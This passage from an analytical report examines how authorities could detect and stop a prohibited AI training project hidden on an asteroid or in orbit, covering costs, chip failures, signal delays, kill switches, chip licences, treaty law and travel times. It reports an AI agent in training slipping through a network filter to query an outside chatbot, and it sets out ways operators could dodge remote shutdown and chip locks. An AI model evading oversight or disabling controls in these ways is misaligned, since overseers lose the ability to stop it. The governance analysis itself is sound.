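
2εσT⁴ − absorbed heat,

where ε measures how well the surface radiates (0.92 for the white paint Forethought assumes), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 20 °C near Earth, the panel emits 770 watts and absorbs 137 from the Sun and Earth, which leaves 633. At 40 °C it sheds 866, because emission rises so steeply with temperature.

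The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought estimates that lighter carbon-fiber panels running at 20 to 40 °C could shed 175 to 360. A 14 MW site would need 1,100 tonnes of the station's radiators, or 40 to 80 tonnes of the lighter panels. No one has flown panels that perform this well at the necessary scale.

This finding also holds in deep space, where radiators work even better. At Ceres, a panel at 20 °C would absorb only about 16 watts per square meter from the Sun, so it would shed around 750. Heat can't radiate to space from inside a tunnel, however, so the operators would have to pump it to the surface. A radiator lying flat on the ground can use only one side, so it needs nearly twice the area.

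### What the cargo costs

For 10,000 H100-equivalents at Ceres, the computers weigh 17 tonnes, the solar panels about 1,200 and the radiators perhaps 80. Forethought puts the current price of launching to low Earth orbit at about $1,500 per kilogram. It expects the price to fall to around $100 if each of SpaceX's Starship rockets can fly about ten times, and to $50 if each can fly 25 times. At today's price, lifting all 1,300 tonnes to low Earth orbit would cost about $2 billion.

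Going farther costs much more, because the ship has to carry propellant for the rest of the trip. NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon depends on 15 Starship launches, according to *NASA's Moon Plan Depends on 15 Starship Launches. There's Just One Problem* (Lapointe, 2026). If each tonne delivered to Ceres required lifting ten tonnes to low orbit, sending the cargo would cost about $19 billion at today's launch price and $1.3 billion at $100 per kilogram.

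The chips are a small part of this. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, gives a price of $27,000 to $40,000 per H100, so 10,000 would cost $270 million to $400 million. Sending 17 tonnes of computers to Ceres would add about $260 million on the same assumptions. At present, then, only a government or a very rich company could afford a training site with its own power supply, but many more organizations could afford one that uses someone else's power.

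### Keeping the chips working

Chips fail often. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. On Earth a technician swaps the part and the training run continues from its last saved state. In orbit nobody can swap parts, and Forethought expects a data center there to lose about 9 percent of its chips each year, or 38 percent over five years. The true rate could be higher or lower, since no one has operated many AI chips in space.

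A 9 percent annual loss of chips hardly affects a short training run. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 301 days instead of 290. But with 1,000 chips, the same run would take about 14.6 years instead of 7.9, because the number of working chips keeps shrinking. With 100 chips, it would never finish. A small project therefore has another strong reason to wait for better algorithms before starting its run, provided that chips last longer when switched off.

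Unlike a satellite, an asteroid base with people or capable robots could replace failed chips. It would need about 900 spares a year to keep 10,000 chips running. The operators could pack the spares in the first shipment or send for them later, but each later shipment would give enforcers another chance to notice the project.

Radiation is harder to judge. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam and saw the first memory problems at a dose of 2,000 rad. According to Forethought, that is nearly three times what a shielded chip would receive in five years at an altitude of 550 km. Radiation can also flip single bits in memory. Error correction repairs most of these flips, and Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip per year. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have one every nine hours to four days. A training run can recover from these errors if it saves its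 state often.

These figures don't apply in open space beyond Earth orbit, where Earth's magnetic field no longer deflects part of the radiation. Jupiter's radiation belts are far more severe. But a few meters of rock would stop most of the radiation, so a tunnel on an asteroid may be a better place for chips than a satellite near Earth.

### The links between chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Forethought points out that today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, far too little for training. Google has proposed flying satellites within about a kilometer of each other, which might raise the capacity of each link to 1,000 or 2,000 gigabits per second. Until something like that works, Forethought expects orbital data centers mostly to run finished models, since separate satellites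 can answer separate requests.

NSDPI argues instead that training and other large batch jobs will move to orbit first, because they can tolerate slow communication with the ground. They can, but a frontier training run depends mainly on the links among its own chips. Nvidia is also promoting its space computer for running models, which fits Forethought's view better.

The weak links between spacecraft matter only if a hidden project spreads its chips over many of them. Chips in one tunnel or on one large station could be connected with ordinary cables, as on Earth. Starcloud wants to build stations from modules of about 40 MW each, enough for nearly 29,000 H100-equivalents at 1.4 kW apiece, but no one has assembled anything like that in space. So a cluster of diverted satellites could run a stolen model fairly easily, but a project training a model needs somewhere solid to put its chips,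 such as a tunnel.

### The supply voyage as warning

As long as chips come from Earth, the project can't start until the cargo arrives. How much this helps enforcers depends on when they find out about the project. In the hypothetical case at the beginning, the response took about 17 months, with a fixed delay of 2 months, a flight of 14 months and 1 month to disable the site. Suppose the cargo ship also takes 14 months, the operators need 2 months to install 10,000 chips, and their training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 9.5 months.

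| First evidence leaves when | Project time | Response time | Enforcers finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cargo departs | 25.5 months | 17 months | 8.5 months early |
| the cargo arrives | 11.5 months | 17 months | 5.5 months late |
| the training run starts | 9.5 months | 17 months | 7.5 months late |

An enforcer alerted at departure can follow the cargo, while one alerted after the machines start has lost the whole 14 months of the flight and the 2 months of installation. If both ships take equally long, the flight time cancels out, and the enforcers succeed when

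fixed delay + time to disable < installation + run.

Distance no longer affects this test, except through a light lag of at most a few hours. If there is evidence at departure, there is no critical distance, even at Neptune. However, a ship that leaves two months later may have a longer flight because the planets have moved.

Enforcers have much less time when the project uses an existing model, because a finished model is dangerous as soon as the chips are installed. They have 16 months from the cargo's departure and finish a month too late. To succeed, they would need a faster ship or a quicker decision. A faster ship is realistic, because heavy cargo often travels slowly to save propellant. According to Evertiq's *Firefly wins $75M subcontract to deliver drones to Moon’s south pole* (2026), Firefly's cargo spacecraft will take 45 days to reach the Moon. The Apollo astronauts got there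 in about three days, so enforcers who learned of such a shipment at launch could be waiting when it arrived.

Better algorithms can also eliminate the enforcers' time advantage from the warning. The table assumes that the operators use the same methods throughout the flight, but they can receive new ones by radio. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the operators obtain the improvements, the run takes less than one month instead of 9.5 by the time the chips are ready. The project then finishes 16.9 months after departure, and the enforcers finish a few days too late. If algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, the enforcers still have about three months to spare.

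A project with few chips may lose no time to the voyage. If it has to wait 18 months for better algorithms before it can use its 1,000 chips, the chips can spend 14 of those months in flight.

Departures are therefore worth watching closely, and that should be easiest in the next few years. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to carry heavy cargo cheaply, with competitors three to five years behind. Current US site approvals allow Starship 145 launches a year, few enough that an authority could inspect every payload. In Forethought's fast scenario, SpaceX makes more than 10,000 launches in 2028, and inspecting them all would be a much larger job.

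Inspectors on the ground would also miss chips that leave from orbit. If SpaceX builds the full Starmind system, 35 of its million satellites would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, all launched legally. The authority would have to track each satellite until someone destroyed it or it burned up in the atmosphere.

Enforcers would get no such warning about chips that reached a settlement before the ban, or after it for a permitted use. A hidden project could take over these chips and receive its model by radio. Enforcers would need to know how many chips each settlement already has, much as nuclear inspectors need an opening inventory of a country's plutonium. If settlers could make advanced chips themselves, enforcers would no longer get any warning from the voyage. Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the Moon (Osmonbekov, 2026), but these could still import their chips from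 Earth.

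## Signals, remote shutdown and the decision to act

Sending a ship is the slowest way to stop a hidden project. Enforcers can first try to switch off its computers by radio or withhold a permission that the chips need to keep working. If both fail, a government has to decide whether its evidence justifies sending a ship and whether the law allows it.

### How long signals take

The table gives the one-way light lag and the time for a full exchange, in which a report travels to Earth and an order travels back immediately. The ranges for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn follow from the distances in *The Distances from the Planets to the Earth*, a page by IMCCE, the French institute that calculates planetary positions. They are slightly wider than the circular-orbit figures given earlier. The last column gives the number of word fragments that 1,000 chips running the stolen model from the earlier example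 would generate during the longest exchange.

| Place | One-way light lag | Report and order | Fragments written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 570,000 |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–44 minutes | 590 million |
| Body 2.7 AU from the Sun | 14–31 minutes | 28–62 minutes | 810 million |
| Jupiter | 33–54 minutes | 66–107 minutes | 1.4 billion |
| Saturn | 67–92 minutes | 2.2–3.1 hours | 2.4 billion |
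| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours | 6.3 billion |

Signal delays hardly matter during a training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 290 days, and an eight-hour delay is about 0.1% of that.

Signal delays matter much more once a dangerous model is running. In eight hours, each of the 4,000 copies on those 1,000 chips could write about a million words of plans, messages or computer code. The operators could also send the model somewhere else. If the model is a file of 3.6 trillion bytes, sending it at one gigabit per second takes eight hours, so an order sent from Earth in response would reach Neptune just as the transfer finished.

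### Stop commands

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops models on the company's own research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Light travels 10.5 million km in that time, about 27 times the distance to the Moon. If OpenAI ran the same system from Earth, halting a model would take 36 seconds on the Moon, 4 to 23 minutes on Mars and about four hours at Neptune.

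The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to intervene, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A message to Saturn and its reply take about as long. So even a company dealing with its own computers can take longer to act than a signal takes to travel to the asteroid belt and back.

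American politicians have begun to argue about who should control such a switch. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security secretary order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down, while a Senate proposal would leave control of the switch to the companies. Stan also reports that some experts doubt a switch is enough, because large models run in many data centers designed to survive the failure of any one, and the developer may not control all of those centers.

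A stop command can shut down a hidden project only if a receiver at the site picks it up and carries it out. People who hide chips in a tunnel won't install a receiver, and if they inherit one, they can unplug it.

Enforcers may still find other equipment at the site that responds to remote commands. In the asteroid example, the chips draw 7 MW from the refinery's power supply. If a few employees are running the project without the mining company's knowledge, its headquarters could send the power plant a shutdown command. The command would arrive within about half an hour, and the employees could block it only by taking over the plant's controls beforehand.

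### Licences that expire

A chip could also need regular permission to keep running. Its maker would build in a lock that opens only for a digitally signed licence with an expiry date, and the authority would send a new licence before the old one ran out. The authority could stop the chip by not renewing its licence, which, unlike a stop command, would work even if no signal reached the chip. OpenAI's Control Room works similarly, in that model output stops if the system itself goes down.

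If every licence expires on a fixed calendar date, the delay between the authority's decision and the shutdown is at most one licence period at any distance. Light lag doesn't add to this delay, because the chip needs no new message to stop. But the chip needs a clock that its owners can't set back. Alternatively, the licence could allow a fixed number of operations, which the chip would count.

Suppose the authority issues 30-day licences to a settlement on Mars. About every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an event called solar conjunction. Hot gas from the Sun can then corrupt radio commands, so engineers stopped sending them for two weeks in November 2023 (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, 2023). For the next conjunction, NASA planned a longer gap of 18 days without contact with any Mars mission, from December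 29, 2025 to January 16, 2026.

A 30-day licence issued on December 28 would have run until January 27, leaving 11 days to renew it after contact resumed. If the authority renews licences every week, one may already be 7 days old when the gap begins, but its remaining 23 days would still cover the 18-day gap. A two-week licence would expire during the gap and stop every compliant chip on Mars, unless a relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun passed on the renewals. The Moon never passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, so a licence there could last a day or even an hour.

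A thirty-day licence is a good defense against slow training but a poor one against a stolen model. In thirty days, 10,000 chips would complete only a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that the training run needs, though 100,000 chips would finish it about a day before the licence expired. A finished model could run as 4,000 copies on just 1,000 chips, and in thirty days those copies would do as much work as a single copy does in 330 years.

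The lock can't stop chips that lack it, such as ordinary H100s. It also fails if someone leaks the authority's signing key or if the operators find a way to remove it. Operators who have the chips to themselves for a year would have plenty of time to try. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on chips, but they consider remote checks immature and expect owners to get around them wherever inspectors don't know the chips' location. An owner could, for instance, decline to install new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip.

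Licences can also shut down systems that people need. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by the data privacy advocate Vishal Sharma, describes hypothetical lunar settlements that rely on AI in orbit to regulate their oxygen. If such a settlement's antenna broke, its licences would lapse and its air supply might fail. Settlers would reasonably demand some unlicensed chips for life support, and the authority would have to keep the number of these chips too small for a dangerous model.

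### Judging the evidence

The first sign of a hidden project will usually be ambiguous, such as more waste heat than a refinery's declared equipment should produce, or an inconsistent cargo record. Enforcers then have to estimate the probability that the site is breaking the ban.

In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 industrial sites in space hide a prohibited project. A telescope survey flags 90 percent of those 10 sites and 5 percent of the others. That produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so a flagged site has only a 15 percent chance of hiding a project. The authority could then check the flagged sites' cargo records. If this check has the same error rates as the survey and its errors are independent, it flags about 8 of the sites with projects and 2 or 3 of the others. A site flagged by both checks has a 77 percent chance of hiding a project. The second check may take weeks,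 which count toward the fixed delay.

How sure the enforcers need to be depends on what they intend to do. If a mistaken intervention costs C, and a correct one prevents harm H, they should act when the probability of guilt exceeds

C ÷ (C + H).

If the harm is twenty times as bad as a mistaken pause in the site's operations, the threshold for demanding a pause is just under 5 percent, and a single alarm is enough. Mistakenly destroying the site with its crew inside would be far worse than a mistaken pause. If it were as bad as the harm, the threshold for destroying the site would be 50 percent, and the enforcers should wait for the second sign.

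A clear rule can shorten this stage. Besides limiting the size of training runs, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors who found 5,000 chips in a tunnel could then prove a violation without learning what the chips were computing. A cluster at the limit would still be hard to notice by its heat at a refinery that uses several megawatts, because sixteen H100s and their cooling draw only about 22 kW.

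### Asking Earth or acting on standing orders

A patrol craft near the asteroid might see the evidence before anyone on Earth does. Its crew or software could ask for instructions and wait, or follow standing orders.

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* argues for standing orders. In its hypothetical example, an early warning satellite has seconds to dodge an approaching spacecraft, too little time for anyone on the ground to approve the maneuver. The article recommends that the US Space Force set the thresholds beyond which a machine may decide alone, build limits on those decisions into its hardware, and have it keep a tamper-proof record that commanders can audit once contact returns.

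The example is weak because the satellite is in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. A signal gets there in about an eighth of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from people and procedures on Earth, and better procedures could shorten it. At Mars and beyond, even an approval given instantly would take minutes or hours to arrive.

A patrol that finds a hidden project usually has time to ask Earth before acting. If training has months left, an hour's wait makes no practical difference, and officials on Earth may have evidence that the patrol lacks. Standing orders are useful when a dangerous model is already running, or when the Sun or a jammer has cut the connection. Without them, a patrol at Mars might have to wait 18 days for contact to return.

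The threshold formula suggests that such orders should let a patrol cut the power to suspicious computers on its own authority, since it can restore the power an hour later with little harm done. The patrol should need approval from Earth to destroy anything or to use force against people. Patrols are expensive and someone could misuse them, so whether to keep them near settlements at all is a separate question.

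### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The main law on such actions is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002). The treaty doesn't mention computing, so any ban on dangerous AI would need a separate agreement. But the treaty does settle who may supervise a site in space and who may visit one.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for its nation's activities in space, including those of private companies. These companies' activities need authorization and "continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty", but the treaty doesn't define "appropriate". A mining company could have its headquarters in one country, launch from a second and register its spacecraft in a third, and each government could leave the supervision to the others.

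Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its crew, in space or on a celestial body. If the United States had registered the mining station, American authorities could order it to shut down and send officers to enforce the order without asking any other government. Chinese authorities could not lawfully do the same. Landing on an asteroid doesn't change who owns the equipment, and Article II prevents any state from claiming the asteroid as its territory.

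Article XII requires treaty members to let each other's representatives into their bases and vehicles on any celestial body "on a basis of reciprocity", so a government that turns visitors away can expect to be turned away too. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that both sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting the facility's work.

Advance notice of a visit gives the operators time to hide or move data and hardware. They could transmit a model or hide a storage drive within hours, but would struggle to remove 5,000 chips and their cooling equipment from an asteroid. The notice need not delay the enforcers, because they can give it during the flight. If a month counts as reasonable notice and the flight takes 14 months, they can announce the visit 13 months after departure.

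The right to visit under Article XII applies only on celestial bodies, so a free-flying station or a cluster of satellites is exempt. Wiener and Hamilton point out that the treaty never defines "celestial bodies", and that lawyers disagree about whether the term covers tiny objects or artificial structures. An asteroid large enough to hold a mine almost certainly qualifies. The article also gives visitors no power to search computers, seize chips or switch anything off.

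Several other articles affect enforcement:

- Article IV forbids military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers on celestial bodies, and nuclear weapons anywhere in space. It allows military personnel for peaceful purposes, which could include inspectors. It doesn't forbid conventional weapons on a spacecraft between planets.
- Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage that its spacecraft does to another member's property, so a strike on an innocent refinery could be expensive.
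- Article IX lets a government request consultations if it believes another's activity could harmfully interfere with peaceful uses of space, but doesn't let it veto the activity.
- Article XI asks governments to publish the nature and location of their space activities as far as is practicable. A false declaration would be useful evidence.
- Under Article XVI a government can leave the treaty with one year's notice. If its hidden project needed longer than that, it could end its duty to admit visitors before the project finished.

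The state of registry has full legal power over AI servers in orbit, so JURIST's commentary goes too far when it describes them as beyond any state's reach. The problem is practical, and Sharma is right that a regulator can't simply board a server in orbit. Sharma proposes that international law require monitoring software built into the hardware to prove compliance in real time. That would help with satellites whose owners cooperate, but it has the same weakness as licences, because a hidden project would use hardware without the software.

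### Sanctions and sabotage

When a government refuses to stop its own project, other governments have to decide how much force to use. Two proposals for restraining AI on Earth differ on this.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which a council led by the United States and China would govern the ban. Its members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could escalate to any other means of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it could change the rules quickly. But if the hidden project belonged to one of the two leading members, the other would probably have to act without the council's approval.

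Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to act without any agreement. They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Each would sabotage the other's project, and since each knows this, neither would try to build one. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be worthless because each side would expect the other to cheat.

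"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions, starting with spying on the developers. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim may mistake the damage for bad luck. After that come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, physical strikes will probably be unnecessary because hacking and insiders should be enough.

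Distance changes how well each of these works. A cyberattack travels at the speed of light and could reach the asteroid in half an hour, but only if the site is connected to an outside network. If a project downloads new algorithms from Earth, enforcers could plant flawed methods or corrupted data among the published papers. A crew that brought everything it needs can avoid this by turning off its receiver. Recruiting an insider is also harder when the whole staff is a few dozen people who left Earth together.

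Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hiding data centers underground is impractical because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They have the world's largest supercomputers in mind, but a few thousand chips in an existing mine tunnel would avoid most of that cost and delay.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting data centers in remote places, so that an attack on one wouldn't endanger a city. An asteroid fits that advice, but deterrence also requires that rivals can strike before the project succeeds. If a strike takes more than a year to arrive, a government that expects to finish within a year has little reason to fear it. Its rivals would have to threaten something closer, such as its satellites or its economy on Earth. That might deter a government, but it would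 have little effect on a self-sufficient group with nothing to lose on Earth.

The two approaches could share one tool. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together disable AI projects. Expiring chip licences could work this way if every renewal needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing. Either government could then stop all licensed chips by refusing to sign, without proving anything to the other. Either could also use that power to blackmail the other's settlements, so both would probably want limits on it before agreeing.

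### How long the fixed delay lasts

Nobody has sent a spacecraft to stop a forbidden activity, so an estimate of the fixed delay has to combine cases from different fields. Some show how long governments take to act on evidence of a secret weapons project, and others show how quickly space agencies can launch at short notice.

| Case | Measured from and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Victus Nox, 2023 | Launch order to liftoff | 27 hours |
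| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | First aerial photographs of the missile sites to naval blockade | 10 days |
| Shenzhou-22, 2025 | Postponed crew return to launch of a replacement capsule | 20 days |
| Soyuz MS-23, 2022–2023 | Coolant leak to launch of a replacement capsule | 10 weeks |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israeli agents' discovery of photographs to air strike | about 6 months |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, 2002–2003 | Public disclosure to first visit by IAEA inspectors | about 6 months |

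Victus Nox, a US Space Force exercise in rapid launch, used a satellite and rocket prepared in advance. China also keeps a spare rocket and capsule ready for its space station, which let it replace a damaged Shenzhou capsule within three weeks. Russia had to bring forward a capsule it was already preparing for a later flight.

The fastest combination is ten days to assess the evidence and decide, followed by a launch within 27 hours, or about 11 days in total. The slowest is six months of assessment and ten weeks of preparation, or a little over eight months. The two months assumed in the earlier examples are therefore plausible only if governments decide within weeks and a suitable ship is ready.

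The upper end of the true range is probably higher. All three launches went only to low Earth orbit, while a ship bound for an asteroid might need several more launches to fill its tanks. Without a ship on standby, the delay would last years. NASA's DART, a small spacecraft that deliberately struck an asteroid in 2022, took more than four years from the start of preliminary design to launch. The list also leaves out violations that no one stopped by force, such as North Korea's nuclear weapons program.

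In the first worked example, project time is 18 months, the flight takes 14 months and disabling the site takes one month. The enforcers finish more than two and a half months early if the fixed delay is 11 days, but five months late if it is eight months. For a flight of that length, the speed of the decision alone can determine whether the enforcers succeed.

They can save much of this time by launching before they have made up their minds. A ship can turn back or simply fly past, and new orders would reach it within minutes or hours. Assessment and decision can then go on during the flight, and response time becomes

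light lag + preparation + the longer of (transit time) and (assessment and decision) + time to disable.

With ten weeks of preparation and six months of deliberation, the total in the example falls from more than 23 months to about 17, and the enforcers succeed with three weeks to spare. The drawback is that more flights are wasted. In the hypothetical survey of 1,000 sites, an authority that launched at every first alarm would send about 50 ships to sites with no hidden project. If it waited for the second sign, it would send only two or three ships to such sites, but would miss one more of the ten hidden projects.

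## How long a spacecraft takes to arrive

Once enforcers have a ship ready to leave, the flight usually takes up most of the response time. Its length depends on both the distance and the motion the ship keeps from Earth, which circles the Sun at about 30 km/s. A departing ship keeps most of that motion, and a chemical rocket adds a few kilometers per second in well under an hour. The ship then coasts for months or years while the Sun's gravity bends its path.

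### The minimum-energy transfer

In 1925 the German engineer Walter Hohmann described the route between two circular orbits that usually uses the least propellant. The spacecraft fires its engine once to enter an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and the target's orbit at the other. It coasts along half the ellipse, then fires again to match the target's speed.

The flight time follows from Kepler's third law. An object on an ellipse whose long axis measures 2a AU takes a^1.5 years to go around the Sun. For an ellipse that reaches from Earth's orbit to an orbit of radius r AU, a is (1 + r)/2. The ship flies only half of it, so

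flight time in years = ½ × ((1 + r)/2)^1.5.

The dwarf planet Ceres orbits at 2.77 AU, so a = 1.885 AU. A full circuit would take 2.6 years, and the flight covers half a circuit, so it takes 1.3 years. The table also gives the delta-v needed to leave an orbit 300 km above Earth and to match the target's motion around the Sun.

| Destination | Flight time | Delta-v to depart (km/s) | Delta-v to match (km/s) |
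|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 259 days | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Ceres | 1.3 years | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Jupiter | 2.7 years | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Saturn | 6.1 years | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Uranus | 16 years | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Neptune | 31 years | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Neptune is 11 times as far from the Sun as Ceres, and the trip takes 24 times as long, about three decades. But a ship that can reach Ceres needs only about a quarter more delta-v to reach Neptune (12.3 km/s in total, up from 9.8).

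For an asteroid 2.5 AU from the Sun, in the inner half of the main belt, the formula gives the 14-month flight used in the earlier examples. The formula doesn't apply to the Moon, which travels around the Sun with Earth and is about three days away.

### Departure windows

A ship on this path arrives on the opposite side of the Sun from where it left, and the target has to be there when it arrives. Mars moves 136 degrees around the Sun during the 259-day flight, so the ship must leave when Mars is 44 degrees ahead of Earth. For a target farther out than Earth, the right alignment comes back every

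1 ÷ (1 − r^−1.5) years.

| Destination | Longest wait for a window | Longest wait plus flight |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 780 days | 2.8 years |
| Ceres | 466 days | 2.6 years |
| Jupiter | 399 days | 3.8 years |
| Saturn | 378 days | 7.1 years |
| Neptune | 367 days | 32 years |

Mars has the longest wait because it moves around the Sun at nearly Earth's pace, so Earth takes more than two years to catch up with it again. Enforcers who have just missed the launch windows for both Mars and Ceres could therefore reach Ceres sooner. If the alarm comes at a random moment, the average wait is half the figure in the table.

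These waits are a serious problem for the first worked example, in which the enforcers finished with only a month to spare. Their ship was ready after two months, so it had to leave in the third. Launch windows to an asteroid at 2.5 AU open 16 months apart, so the chance that one opens in that month is about one in sixteen. The chance of being able to leave then is a little better, since windows stay open for several weeks.

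The operators of a hidden project can also plan around launch windows. If they switch on 10,000 chips on Mars just after a window closes, they finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 9.5 months, while the next minimum-energy ship from Earth arrives after 34 months. Enforcers can leave outside the window only if their ship has spare delta-v.

### What real missions took

Five spacecraft have traveled beyond Neptune's distance, all of them much faster than the formula predicts. One, Voyager 2, left Earth in August 1977 and flew past all four outer planets. The most recent, New Horizons, left for Pluto on January 19, 2006 and passed Jupiter in February 2007, according to NASA's *New Horizons* (2015). It later crossed the orbits of Saturn, Uranus and Neptune without going near the planets, and the Planetary Science Institute's *New Horizons* lists the dates.

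| Orbit reached | Minimum-energy flight | Voyager 2 | New Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Saturn | 6.1 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Uranus | 16 years | 8.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Neptune | 31 years | 12.0 years | 8.6 years |

Neither craft stopped anywhere, and missions that have to stop generally take longer than the formula predicts. Juno, which orbits Jupiter, left in August 2011 and arrived in July 2016, after 4.9 years. Europa Clipper left for Jupiter in October 2024 and should arrive in April 2030, after 5.5 years. Psyche left in October 2023 for a metal-rich asteroid at 2.9 AU and should arrive in August 2029, after 5.8 years. The formula predicts 1.4 years for that trip.

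Weight explains part of the difference. New Horizons weighed less than half a tonne and flew on one of the most powerful rockets of its time, while Europa Clipper weighs about six tonnes. Heavier craft make up for a slower start with *gravity assists*, close passes by a planet that change a ship's speed without using propellant.

Relative to the planet, the ship leaves as fast as it arrived, but in a different direction. Because the planet is moving, this turn changes the ship's speed around the Sun. A ship on the minimum-energy path reaches Jupiter's orbit at 7.4 km/s, while Jupiter moves at 13.1 km/s, so Jupiter overtakes it at a relative speed of 5.6 km/s. A close pass can swing the ship around until it leaves nearly in Jupiter's direction of travel at about 18 km/s, almost enough to escape the Sun. Foust notes that Voyager 2 was launched with only enough speed to reach Jupiter, but it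 was able to continue to Neptune by gaining speed in this way. New Horizons also gained speed at Jupiter, leaving at about 23 km/s. According to daviddarling.info's *New Horizons Pluto-Kuiper Belt mission*, the pass cut five years from the trip to Pluto.

Gravity assists closer to home tend to lengthen the trip. Juno spent its first two years on a loop that brought it back past Earth, and Europa Clipper's route passes Mars and then Earth on the way to Jupiter. *Online Astronomy eText* warns that such routes can take far too long for human travelers. Assists also depend on where the planets are. The alignment that Voyager 2 used recurs about every 175 years, and New Horizons had to leave before February 3, 2006 to get an assist from Jupiter. An enforcement ship that has to leave within weeks of an alarm will seldom have a useful assist available.

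As a first estimate, the formula gives travel times that are too short for a heavy ship that has to stop at its destination using today's rockets, such as one carrying inspectors or robots able to search a mine. It overestimates the time for a light probe that flies past.

### Passing, striking or stopping

A ship that only has to pass a site or hit it can skip the second engine burn. How much this saves follows from the rocket equation:

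mass at departure ÷ mass at arrival = e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed).

The best chemical engines expel exhaust at about 4.4 km/s. A ship that stops at Ceres uses 9.8 km/s of delta-v, so each tonne that arrives requires about nine tonnes in Earth orbit. Flying past Ceres instead uses 4.9 km/s, which reduces the requirement to about three tonnes.

The enforcers could instead use the saved propellant to travel faster. If a ship travels much faster than the planets move, ignoring the Sun's gravity still gives a rough estimate of its flight time. A ship with a delta-v of V that doesn't stop covers a distance d in a time of d ÷ V. A ship that stops has to save half its delta-v for braking, so it travels at half the speed and takes 2d ÷ V. With a delta-v of 30 km/s, a 3 AU trip takes 173 days without stopping and 346 days with a stop at the end.

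The faster ship can do much less when it arrives. At 30 km/s it covers the last 1,000 km in 33 seconds. It can take photographs, listen for radio signals or release something to hit the site, but it can't search a tunnel or arrest anyone. But each kilogram that hits the site at that speed carries as much energy as 108 kg of TNT. For comparison, DART weighed about 580 kg and struck its asteroid at about 6 km/s, with the energy of 2.6 tonnes of TNT.

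This limits how much enforcers gain by launching before deciding what to do. Officials can redirect a ship built to stop so that it flies past instead. If they send one that can't brake, they can choose only whether it hits the site or misses.

### Faster flights

Dividing distance by average speed gives a quick estimate for any faster ship. At an average of 10 km/s, each astronomical unit takes 173 days. At 30 km/s, which no spacecraft has averaged on an outward trip, it takes 58 days. New Horizons averaged about 18 km/s between the orbits of Earth and Jupiter and about 16 km/s from there to Pluto, because the Sun's gravity kept slowing it down.

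An engine that never shuts off would do far better. The ship accelerates for half the distance, turns around and brakes for the other half. Starting from rest, it covers ½ × a × (t/2)² in the first half of the trip, where a is its acceleration and t the total time. Setting that equal to half the distance d gives

t = 2 × √(d ÷ a).

A spacecraft travelling 4 AU takes 57 days if it accelerates at one hundredth of Earth's gravity (0.098 meters per second squared) for the first half of the trip and decelerates at the same rate for the second half. The travel time is twice the square root of distance divided by acceleration, and the square root here is 2.47 million seconds.

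| Distance | Average of 10 km/s | Average of 30 km/s | Constant thrust at 1/100 gravity | Delta-v for constant thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 173 days | 58 days | 29 days | 242 km/s |
| 4 AU | 1.9 years | 231 days | 57 days | 485 km/s |
| 10 AU | 4.7 years | 1.6 years | 90 days | 766 km/s |
| 30 AU | 14 years | 4.7 years | 157 days | 1,330 km/s |

With such a ship, distance would affect travel time much less. A trip to Neptune would take less than three times as long as one to an asteroid 4 AU away, and nobody would have to wait for a launch window.

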